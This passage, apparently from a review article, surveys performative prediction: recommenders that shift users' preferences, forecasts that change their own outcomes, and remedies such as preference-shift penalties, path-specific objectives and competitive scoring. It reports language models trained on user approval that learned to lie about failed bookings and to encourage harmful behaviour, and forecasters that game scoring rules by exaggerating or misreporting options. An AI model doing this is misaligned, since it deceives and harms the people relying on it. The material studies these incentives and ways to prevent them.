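Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of consenting users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Showing users more posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents made them feel about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them fewer made them feel about two points warmer.

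These results support the second step of Russell's argument, that a feed can change what people think, but they support the rest less strongly. On X, the algorithm did not significantly change how strongly people identified with a party or how much they disliked the other side, so the experiment did not show it producing the more extreme partisans Russell describes. None of the three experiments tested whether people's clicks became easier to predict, or whether any algorithm had learned to change people because doing so increased its reward.

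Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, gave some Spotify users personalised podcast recommendations and others the most popular podcasts. Personalisation increased listening by 29% and reduced the variety of each person's listening by about 12%, but it increased variety across the whole population by about 6%. Listeners might therefore become easier to predict from their own histories even as they become less like each other.

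*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) uses the entropy of people's past behaviour to estimate the limit on how well any recommender could predict their next choice with a list of N suggestions. Researchers could compare this limit for people randomly assigned to different feeds. However, a feed that shows fewer kinds of video lowers the entropy of people's choices even if their preferences stay the same. A fair test would end by offering everyone the same unpersonalised selection and checking which group's choices were easier to predict.

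### Language models trained for approval

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, a model that helped users book travel learned to tell some of them that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In another, a model acting as a therapist learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded this.

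Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, a model learned to manipulate them while treating the others properly, so an average over all conversations could look fine. Adding safety training and having another model filter out bad responses helped in some settings, but led to subtler manipulation in others.

The reward in this experiment was user approval, which did not depend on predicting what users would do. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on people's reactions, which could include clicks and engagement, can produce manipulation aimed at the most susceptible users. It is not evidence that models learn to make people predictable. The users were also simulated, and the researchers chose how many would be susceptible.

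### Penalising a shift in preferences

Carroll and colleagues propose that before deploying a recommender, a company should estimate how it would change users' preferences and penalise the recommender for suspicious changes. They choose a baseline they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from it, so they don't have to define a bad change. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is how those preferences would have developed if the user had seen randomly selected content, which approximates having no recommender.

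The penalty compares engagement under the user's actual preferences with the engagement that the same items would have produced under the baseline preferences:

D = Σ E[engagement under actual preferences − engagement under baseline preferences]

Suppose a service shows someone one video on each of two evenings. At first, the person has a 60% chance of clicking on a cooking video and a 40% chance of clicking on a political one. A cooking video leaves these preferences alone. A political video on the first evening changes them, so that on the second evening the chances are 10% for cooking and 95% for politics. Assume for now that a random selection would have left the person unchanged. The expected clicks are:

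| Videos on both evenings | Actual preferences | Baseline preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Politics | 1.35 | 0.80 | 2.15 |

A recommender that maximises clicks over the two evenings chooses politics. The penalty D is 0 for cooking and 0.55 for politics, because politics gets 0.55 more clicks than it would have got if the person had not changed. Maximising actual clicks minus a multiple of D is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the first two columns. With equal weights, cooking scores 2.40 and politics 2.15, so the recommender chooses cooking.

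In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues gave equal weight to engagement under the actual preferences, the initial preferences and the preferences that random lists would have produced. These are the totals per user:

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random lists | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
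| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The far-sighted recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, but the content its users chose would have had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both baselines. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher sums mainly show that the training worked. The penalty reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%, though it was still within 8% of the ordinary myopic recommender's.

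A real company can't observe preferences, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 records of simulated users' choices. When they trained recommenders using this network instead of the simulated users' actual preferences, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 on the true measure, compared with 3.36 without the penalty. A company can also use the network to rate recommenders before release. Its estimate for the far-sighted recommender without a penalty was too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still below its estimate for the penalised one. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. It also relies on data from people whom earlier recommenders have already influenced, although the researchers propose a way to estimate those people's initial preferences.

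The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose a random selection of videos would also have interested the person in politics, so that the chances on the second evening would have been 30% for cooking and 80% for politics. With this baseline, politics gets 1.20 clicks and cooking 0.90, and the sums change to 2.55 for politics and 2.10 for cooking. The recommender now chooses politics, although its own effect on the person is the same as before. A random feed also shifts preferences, as the drift towards 80° in the simulation illustrates. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline avoids this problem, but it penalises changes that they would have made anyway.

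Carroll and colleagues respond that they use several baselines to hedge between reasonable definitions of value, and that current systems in effect apply no penalty for changing people. In the example, adding the initial preferences to the sum nearly produces a tie, 3.35 for politics and 3.30 for cooking. They also accept that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the penalty will sometimes fall on a harmless recommender.

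### Removing the path through the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the agent's reward for changing people instead of adding a penalty. Their method uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what among an agent's decisions, its rewards and other facts about the world. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision to that thing and on to a reward.

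Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a diagram of this kind for far-sighted recommenders. One chain leads from a recommendation to a click and then to the reward, as the designer intended. Another leads from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and their rewards. Because of this second chain, the recommender may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

A path-specific objective counts only the reward that arrives through the intended chains. Designers would apply it as follows:

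1. They decide which parts of the world are delicate, meaning that it is hard to write a suitable reward for them and easy to cause harm by manipulating them. For a recommender, these might be users' preferences.
2. They choose a default, such as recommending at random.
3. They estimate how the delicate parts would develop under the default.
4. They score each possible action by the reward it would earn if the delicate parts developed that way, whatever the action would really do to them.

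In the original video example, the method scores both plans by the baseline column alone. Politics gets 0.80 and cooking gets 1.20, so the recommender chooses cooking. The recommender gets no credit for the 95% chance of a click on the second evening, because that chance depends on having changed the person. The method therefore resembles Carroll and colleagues' penalty with no weight on actual preferences.

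An agent trained this way does not try to keep the delicate parts fixed. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which is worth 10, while the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent takes the long route, because it scores its options as if the person stayed on the path. But if the person has already fallen in, the path-specific agent takes the short route.

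This answers part of an objection that Kasirzadeh and Evans raise against rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of a user's preferences. If the user becomes interested in politics on their own, such a recommender would keep showing them very little political content. A path-specific recommender can start each new decision from the user's current preferences, so it can respond to the new interest without having had an incentive to create it.

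Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site from 2020. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, since a site may reasonably build loyalty by serving readers well. They changed the score used to select recommenders so that it no longer rewarded changes in interests. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, while loyalty changed as much as before. There was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Three ways of setting the baseline worked about equally well, and none added more than 15% to the training time.

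Interests still drifted. On this site even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate parts are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people already face influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since seven weeks of an algorithmic feed changed some political opinions, whether or not the algorithm had an incentive to change them.

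The method also depends on causal knowledge that is hard to get. Beyond a single step, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much of a reward came through a particular causal chain, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. They have to observe or estimate preferences, and decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which is partly a moral question.

Both methods can still select videos that change a person's preferences, as a small change to the video example shows. Suppose the person starts with a 65% chance of clicking on politics instead of 40%, and everything else stays the same. Politics is now the better choice under both the baseline and the actual preferences, so the path-specific objective and the equally weighted penalty both select it. The person's interest in cooking still falls from 60% to 10%. To prevent this, a designer would have to penalise the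 change in preferences itself, which would also penalise changes the person would welcome.

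## Public forecasts that influence their own outcome

A recommender influences people through what it chooses to display, while a forecaster can change the outcome just by publishing a number. In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made accurate economic forecasts impossible. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account of his reasoning, any forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Morgenstern thought the same problem affected all forecasts of social events, but not of natural ones. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote an essay on the self-fulfilling prophecy, which comes true because people believe it.

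Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked when a public prediction could come true even though it changes events. They studied prices. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied elections, where a forecast can attract voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a forecaster can, in principle, allow for the reaction in advance.

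Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For each point above 50 in a published forecast, the candidate loses half a point, because some supporters decide they needn't vote. If a pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 55%, but if the pollster announces 56.7%, the candidate gets 56.7%. The second forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after it is announced. In mathematical terms, it is a fixed point of the reaction function, which gives the outcome each possible forecast would produce.

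A self-consistent forecast always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument uses a square chart with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A continuous reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

In practice, however, a small change in a forecast can cause a large change in how people react. For example, a school counsellor may give extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cut-off. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) also found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved model economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. The 1954 proofs showed that a self-consistent forecast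 exists, but they did not give an efficient way to find it.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find forecasts that are correct on average, even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, provided that the outcome lies in a bounded range. In one example, an event happens one percentage point more often than announced if the announced chance is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. No single announcement is correct, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure is correct on average. The forecaster doesn't need to know how the outcome depends on the forecast, and can instead announce forecasts, observe the outcomes and apply an existing learning algorithm. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the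 number of observations.

Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic about whether an accurate public forecast is possible. But a forecaster paid according to a score may have no reason to give one.

### Forecasting a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes:

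f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcing a 30% chance of a run produces one 24.6% of the time, and announcing 70% produces one 71.8% of the time. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because each makes one of the brackets zero. The table gives the expected log score for these and two other forecasts. The log score is minus the surprise, so a score closer to zero is better.

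| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | −0.252 |

Among the three honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally under the log rule, and 60% scores much worse. The rule rewards certainty here, whether the bank probably survives or probably fails. Under any strictly proper rule, at least one of the two outer forecasts scores better than 60%, because the honest score is convex.

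A forecaster that maximises its score would announce 97.3% rather than any of the three honest forecasts. Compared with an honest 90%, this announcement loses 0.018 through inaccuracy but gains 0.091 because the outcome becomes less uncertain. It exaggerates the danger and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would. Under the Brier rule, the best announcement is that a run is certain, and the actual chance is then 94.6%. The exaggeration depends on the reaction function invented for this example, and with a slightly different function, a forecast that was too reassuring could score best.

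### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post that preceded the paper, notes that proper scoring rules are designed only to reward accurate forecasts and don't account for what a forecaster gains by making the outcome more predictable.

With two possible outcomes, the balance takes only a few lines of algebra. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is *p*. Under a proper rule, a forecaster who announces *p* when the true probability is f(p) expects to score G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). If the forecaster raises *p* a little, the expected score changes at this rate:

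G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p) f′(p)

The first term pulls the forecast towards the truth. The second is the reward for steering, and it depends on how strongly the forecast moves the outcome (f′) and on how much more a forecaster can score when the outcome is more certain (G′). The two cancel at the best-scoring forecast, unless that forecast is 0 or 1, so:

p − f(p) = f′(p) G′(p) / G″(p)

The error is zero only by coincidence, either because a small change in the forecast would not affect the outcome or because the forecast is at the lowest point of the curve G, which is 50% for the log and Brier rules. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for any number of outcomes. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast that gives every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is both best-scoring and self-consistent.

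This applies even when people react weakly. Suppose 70% is the only self-consistent forecast for some event, and each point the announcement moves away from 70% shifts the actual chance by 0.2 points in the same direction. Under the Brier rule, the best announcement is 76.7%, which makes the actual chance 71.3%. The expected loss falls only from 0.2100 to 0.2073, so a learner might need a great many forecasts to discover the advantage. If each point shifts the actual chance by 0.4 points instead, the best announcement is 100%, and the event happens 82% of the time.

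Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

distance between the announced and actual probabilities ≤ L_f L_G / γ

L_f is the forecaster's influence, the most that the actual probabilities can move per unit of change in the forecast. L_G is the steepest slope of the honest score G and measures the greatest reward for steering. γ is the smallest curvature of G and measures how heavily the rule penalises a misreport. The error is therefore small if the forecaster has little influence or if the rule penalises misreports heavily relative to how much it rewards certainty.

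For two outcomes under the Brier rule, the announced probability can be wrong by at most half of L_f. Under the log rule, G's slope grows without limit near 0 and 1, but its curvature also grows there. A version of the bound that uses the slope and curvature at the forecast itself limits the error to about 0.22 times L_f. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome's probability by at most 0.1 points, the forecast can be wrong by up to 5 points under the Brier rule and 2.2 under the log rule.

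The researchers then simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier rule. They started 1,000 runs, each with a randomly generated linear reaction function, and 948 finished. The distance between the announced and actual probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs, so errors of more than 5–10% were common. But these random reactions made the forecaster very influential. In an average run, the actual probabilities could move by up to 0.56 times as much as the forecast did, which is probably far more than most published forecasts can shift their outcomes.

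### Designing a better scoring rule

The formula for two outcomes suggests that a designer can reduce the error by choosing a rule whose slope is always small compared with its curvature. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/K everywhere, and the error is at most L_f/K. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can make the error as small as desired.

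Such a rule makes some forecasts matter far more than others. If L_f is 1 and the designer wants errors of at most one percentage point, K has to be 100. The rule then penalises a small mistake about 17 million times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is a half. A system trained with this rule might predict badly around 50%, because errors there hardly affect its score. Accepting errors of up to five points reduces the ratio to about 28. The researchers prove that under any rule with such a guarantee, the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

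A forecaster that is almost perfectly honest still prefers some honest forecasts to others. The exponential rule gives higher scores for higher probabilities, so in the bank example it favours the forecast of a 90% chance of a run. If a designer applied the same rule to the probability that the bank survives, it would favour the forecast of a 10% chance of a run. This would protect the bank, but only because the designer already knew which outcome was better and gave the forecaster a reason to bring it about.

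With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction with a given L_f. A forecast of whether a run happens can be wrong only by being too high or too low. A forecast of whether a price will rise, fall or stay the same can also change in directions that leave the honest score G unchanged. A small misreport in such a direction by itself lowers the forecaster's score very little, so the forecaster gains overall if the public reacts in a way that makes the outcome more certain. However, the proven unavoidable error is small, at about 0.013 times L_f when influence is weak, and a designer may still find a rule that is accurate enough for a particular purpose.

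### Optimal forecasts and stable forecasts

A designer can change what counts as a solution instead of changing the rule. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt distinguished two standards in the 2020 paper that founded the study of performative prediction. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the outcomes it would cause. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have better predicted the outcomes that the first model caused. In the bank example under the log rule, 97.3% is the optimal forecast, and 10%, 60% and 90% are the stable ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for probability forecasts under a strictly proper rule, stable and self-consistent mean the same thing.

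Developers can check stability by retraining the model on the outcomes collected after deployment and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality is much harder, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because it requires knowing what outcomes every other model would have caused. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a point never contradict the model, even if a different model would have a lower loss.

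Perdomo considers this a serious weakness of stability. In the example where the event happens one percentage point more or less often than announced, the calibrated forecasts near 50% have a Brier loss of 0.25, the highest of any forecast, while announcing 0% or 100% has a loss of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. But squared error gives no reason to prefer one extreme announcement over the other, since both score equally well, even though the event almost never happens after an announcement of 0% and almost always happens after one of 100%. If the event were a bank run, that difference would matter a great deal to people outside the newspaper.

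Training for stability removes the reward for steering, and the simplest way to do it is repeated retraining, as in the watch-time example. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and starts by announcing a 50% chance of a run at each. Runs happen 47.6% of the time, so it announces 47.6% next, and then 44.6%. After ten rounds it announces 12%, and the forecasts continue towards 10%. If it had started at 70%, it would have reached 88% after ten rounds and continued towards 90%. The 60% forecast is also stable, but any small departure from it grows with each round.

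Training in small steps can have the same effect. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse training that treats the outcome as given when it adjusts the forecast. This removes the second term of the rate of change above, G′(p) f′(p), and leaves only the term that moves the forecast towards the truth. Ordinary supervised learning works this way, but reinforcement learning on the score of the system's own live forecasts keeps both terms. At an honest forecast of 90% in the bank example, the average supervised update is zero, while the average reinforcement learning update raises the forecast. Choosing among versions of the system by their live scores would reward steering again, as it did for the simulated news recommender.

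A prediction market's forecast can also be nearly self-consistent. In a model by Oesterheld and colleagues, this happens in equilibrium when many traders each have a small effect on the forecast, because none of them can gain much by moving it to change the outcome.

None of these methods determines which stable forecast the system reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the result depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure, and nothing pushes the system towards the most predictable outcome. But it does not protect the bank, whose fate depends on whether the first forecast was above or below 60%.

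Chance can also make the bad outcome more likely. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies groups whose members must decide whether to contribute to preventing a shared loss. In the simplest version, everyone trusts the forecast and contributes only if it implies that their own contribution will bring the group to the threshold. Suppose a group of ten needs five contributors and the forecaster names exactly five people. Each of the five contributes because the other four are not enough, and the rest do not because five others will. The forecast comes true and the group succeeds. A forecast that nobody will contribute also comes true, because no single contribution would reach the threshold, and the group fails.

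Retraining a forecaster for accuracy does not favour the first of these. If the forecaster starts with a random guess about each person and then repeatedly predicts whatever people did last time, 252 of the 1,024 possible sets of starting guesses lead to success and 772 lead to nobody contributing. Góis and colleagues prove that retraining for accuracy minimises welfare with high probability in their model. Training a forecaster to take welfare into account increases cooperation in their simulations but reduces accuracy.

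Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a cautious operator could limit the use of such a system to cases where there is a single self-consistent forecast and its consequences are acceptable. The operator would need to know a good deal about how people will react. Other proposals are to have the system forecast what each available option would lead to, or to redesign it so that it does not choose among self-consistent forecasts.

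### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate benchmark that compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In August 2026 a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is also open to people, and de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted AI systems in five of the top ten places.

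Some AI forecasting contests ask about events that have not yet happened. Metaculus' *FutureEval* gives major AI models a fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions and scores them as the questions resolve. It also runs tournaments in which developers enter their own bots for a share of $175,000 a year. Models cannot look up or remember the answers to such questions, but their forecasts could, in principle, affect the outcomes used to score them.

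According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), an AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The contest does not adjust the model after each question, so the live score does not train it to steer outcomes. Separate training on already resolved questions does not train it to do so either. Developers who compare versions of a bot by their live results do select somewhat for steering, though the differences they see will mostly reflect skill and luck.

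The bots also have very little influence over most of what they forecast. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring 2026 contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. If raising a published forecast by one percentage point moved the true probability by a hundredth of a point, the forecast with the best expected Brier score would differ from the true probability by at most half a point.

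The influence of these forecasts could grow as more people read and act on them. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already publishes probabilities from three AI forecasting companies, with their reasoning, beside those of human experts and the Metaculus community. AI forecasts that were accurate when few people acted on them may not be as accurate when many do. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well a predictor tested on one group will do in a wider population when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, people in the test group make the predictions come true, while everyone else makes them fail. Using German employment records, the researchers calculate how this could affect a system that assigns job seekers to training according to their predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The more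 people the system assigns to training, the weaker the guarantee about its accuracy elsewhere.

Betting creates a more direct incentive to influence events than contest scores do. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Suppose a bot holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. Every percentage point added to the chance of the event is worth $100 to the bot's owner, even if the increase makes the outcome less predictable. The owner has this incentive as soon as the bot places the bet. The bot would learn to act on that incentive only if it could affect the event and its developers trained it on its profits or kept the most profitable versions.

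## Forecasts of what each option would lead to

A public forecast changes the outcome because people act on it. When a single decision-maker controls the response, a forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting the outcome of each possible decision separately. Climate scientists make such conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under several levels of future emissions.

Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of becoming severe if the government does nothing and a 25% chance if it intervenes, and the government intervenes whenever the forecast is above 50%. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) uses these probabilities to show that there may be no correct single forecast. If the forecast is 80%, the government intervenes and the chance falls to 25%, but if the forecast is 25%, the government does nothing and the chance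 stays at 80%. A pair of forecasts, 80% without intervention and 25% with it, is correct whatever the government decides.

This works only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the decision. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, write the condition as:

P(outcome | decision, forecast) = P(outcome | decision)

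They prove that someone who knows only which things can affect which can be certain that a correct conditional forecast exists only if this condition holds. The condition would fail for a forecast of how likely a bank run is with and without a central bank loan, because depositors might read the forecast and withdraw their savings either way. Options can also be too broad. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant, which still lets the forecaster influence which dish the diner orders.

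### Lying about the option nobody takes

Conditional forecasts also create a new way to steer, because events test only the forecast for the chosen option. Othman and Sandholm described this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, one option has a 50% chance of success and the other has a 25% chance. Suppose these are a manager's plans A and B, and the manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. Under the log rule, the forecaster does better by understating plan A:

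| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan chosen | Actual chance of success | Expected log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.562 |

The lie halves the manager's chance of success, and the manager will not be able to detect it from their records, because plan B succeeds as often as the forecaster said it would and nobody finds out how plan A would have gone.

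Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the manager always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so a correct forecast of failure scores as much as an equally confident and correct forecast of success. With two outcomes, the expected score for an honest forecast under any symmetric, strictly proper rule is lowest at 50%, so it is always higher for plan B than for plan A. Under the Brier rule, it is −0.1875 for plan B and −0.25 for plan A.

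An asymmetric rule can give a higher reward for success. The exponential rule from the bank example would make plan A more rewarding. But the designer would then have to specify how good each outcome is, which is hard when there are many.

The forecaster may even gain by lying about the option the manager does take. Suppose another manager takes plan B only if its forecast is at least 40%. The true chance under plan B is 25%, so honest forecasts lead to plan A and a Brier score of −0.25. If the forecaster says 40% for plan B, the manager takes it and the expected score is −0.21. Boeken and colleagues prove that whenever some outcomes are easier to forecast than others, there are ways of reacting to forecasts that make an ordinary scoring rule reward false forecasts of this kind.

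### A hospital that rations extra care

Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct for these patients. A forecast of 90% gets them the extra care, so only 20% die, and a model retrained on that result will predict 20%. Later patients of this type then get no extra care and 90% die, so the forecast keeps alternating between 90% and 20% as the model is retrained.

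The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, but it leads to more deaths than a higher forecast would. At 70% or below, patients get no extra care and 90% of them die, so the score improves as the forecast gets closer to 90%. Just above 70%, patients get the extra care and only 20% die, so the forecast is badly wrong.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the option with the lower predicted mortality. The best-scoring pair also withholds the care:

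| Forecast | Extra care? | Patients who die | Expected log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single forecast of 70% | No | 90% | 0.441 |
| Single forecast just above 70% | Yes | 20% | 1.035 |
| 90% without care, 20% with it (honest) | Yes | 20% | 0.500 |
| 90% without care, 95% with it | No | 90% | 0.325 |

The last pair has the lowest loss because death without extra care is more predictable than survival with it. The false forecast of 95% adds nothing to the loss, since no patient receives the care that would disprove it.

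Most of these patients can also die when forecasts are right on average. Perdomo proposed randomised forecasts for cases with a sudden jump. Here, those forecasts would be almost exactly 70% for everyone, but slightly above the threshold for two in seven patients. Those patients would get extra care, and overall mortality would be 70%, as predicted.

### Accurate medical models that do harm

A medical model can have similar effects without any incentive to steer, as in the radiotherapy example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed the outcomes and so was useless for making decisions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. In the intensive care example, if the model's 90% forecast was still right after deployment, using the model would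 have saved nobody. A hospital that kept only models whose calibration stayed stable would therefore reject those that helped.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital uses a model to predict patients' chances of survival and offers ECMO only to those with at least a 10% chance. The model puts patients who have had a stem-cell transplant below that. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse. Because none of them receive it, nobody notices improvements in ECMO that would have helped them.

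For decisions like these, *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) recommends predicting what would happen under each option. One of its examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Doctors had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which had kept their death rate low. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to admit, they might have sent these patients home, and more of them would have died.

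Forecasts for each option can also help people who disagree about goals. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over whether job training should go to the unemployed people at highest risk of staying out of work or to those at moderate risk, who might benefit more. Swiss data suggested that the high-risk group would benefit most, so giving them priority would serve both aims. A forecast of each person's risk would not have shown this, because it leaves out how much training would help.

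A model asked for both forecasts may still be unable to learn them from hospital records, because patients who received extra care may have differed from those who did not, as the patients with asthma did. For their main results, Boeken and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both the decision and the outcome.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the others. If *s* is a symmetric, strictly proper score such as the log score, the first forecaster receives:

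S₁ = s(first forecaster) − average of s(the other forecasters)

Only forecasts for the chosen option count. With two forecasters under the log rule, the outcome's entropy adds the same amount to both expected losses, so it cancels and only the divergences are left:

expected S₁ = divergence of the second forecast − divergence of the first

If the decision-maker chooses a more predictable option, both forecasters' ordinary scores rise by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage. For the same reason, neither gains by making the outcome less predictable. A forecaster can outscore the other only by predicting the results of the chosen option more accurately.

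In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast that anyone gives for it. Suppose one forecaster tells the hospital that 95% of patients would die with extra care, and the other truthfully says 20%. The hospital goes by the 20% and gives the care. The liar's forecast is then badly wrong and scores −1.91, while the honest forecaster scores +1.91. If both tell the same lie, the hospital withholds the care and both score 0, but either could gain 1.91 by switching to the truth. A forecaster also loses by making the worse option look good. Saying that only 10% would die without extra care can get the hospital to withhold it, but 90% of the patients then die and the liar scores −1.76.

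In an equilibrium, no forecaster could gain by changing only their own forecasts. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the truly preferred option and all the forecasters are honest about that option.

The decision-maker may want to consider the less favourable forecasts too. With two forecasters, averaging the forecasts gives the same guarantee for most ordinary kinds of preferences. With three or more, all of them might understate the best option so badly that no single forecaster could correct the average. Hudson (2024), an earlier version of the paper, solves this by occasionally leaving a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

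Forecasts for the options not taken can still be wrong. If a forecast is wrong enough, a rival forecaster can gain by making that option look attractive enough for the decision-maker to choose it. This hardly limits lying in the hospital example, because the two options' outcomes differ so much. One forecaster could say that 50% of patients would die without extra care, and the other could expose the lie only by giving a figure below 20%, which would be further from the truth. If the decision-maker always chose an option on which the forecasters disagreed, they would have an incentive to be honest about every option, but even slight errors in their forecasts could then lead to a bad choice.

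Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that guarantees the best choice, whatever the decision-maker prefers, must subtract the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own score. The rule can also include a term that depends only on the others' forecasts, but nothing else. Training on an ordinary score is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts.

Competitive scoring also makes it practical to divide options finely, for example by dish as well as by restaurant. The decision-maker splits the options into two halves, asks how things would turn out if the search continued within each half, and keeps the half with the better forecast. Repeating this to choose among 1,024 options takes ten comparisons.

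### Tests on small neural networks

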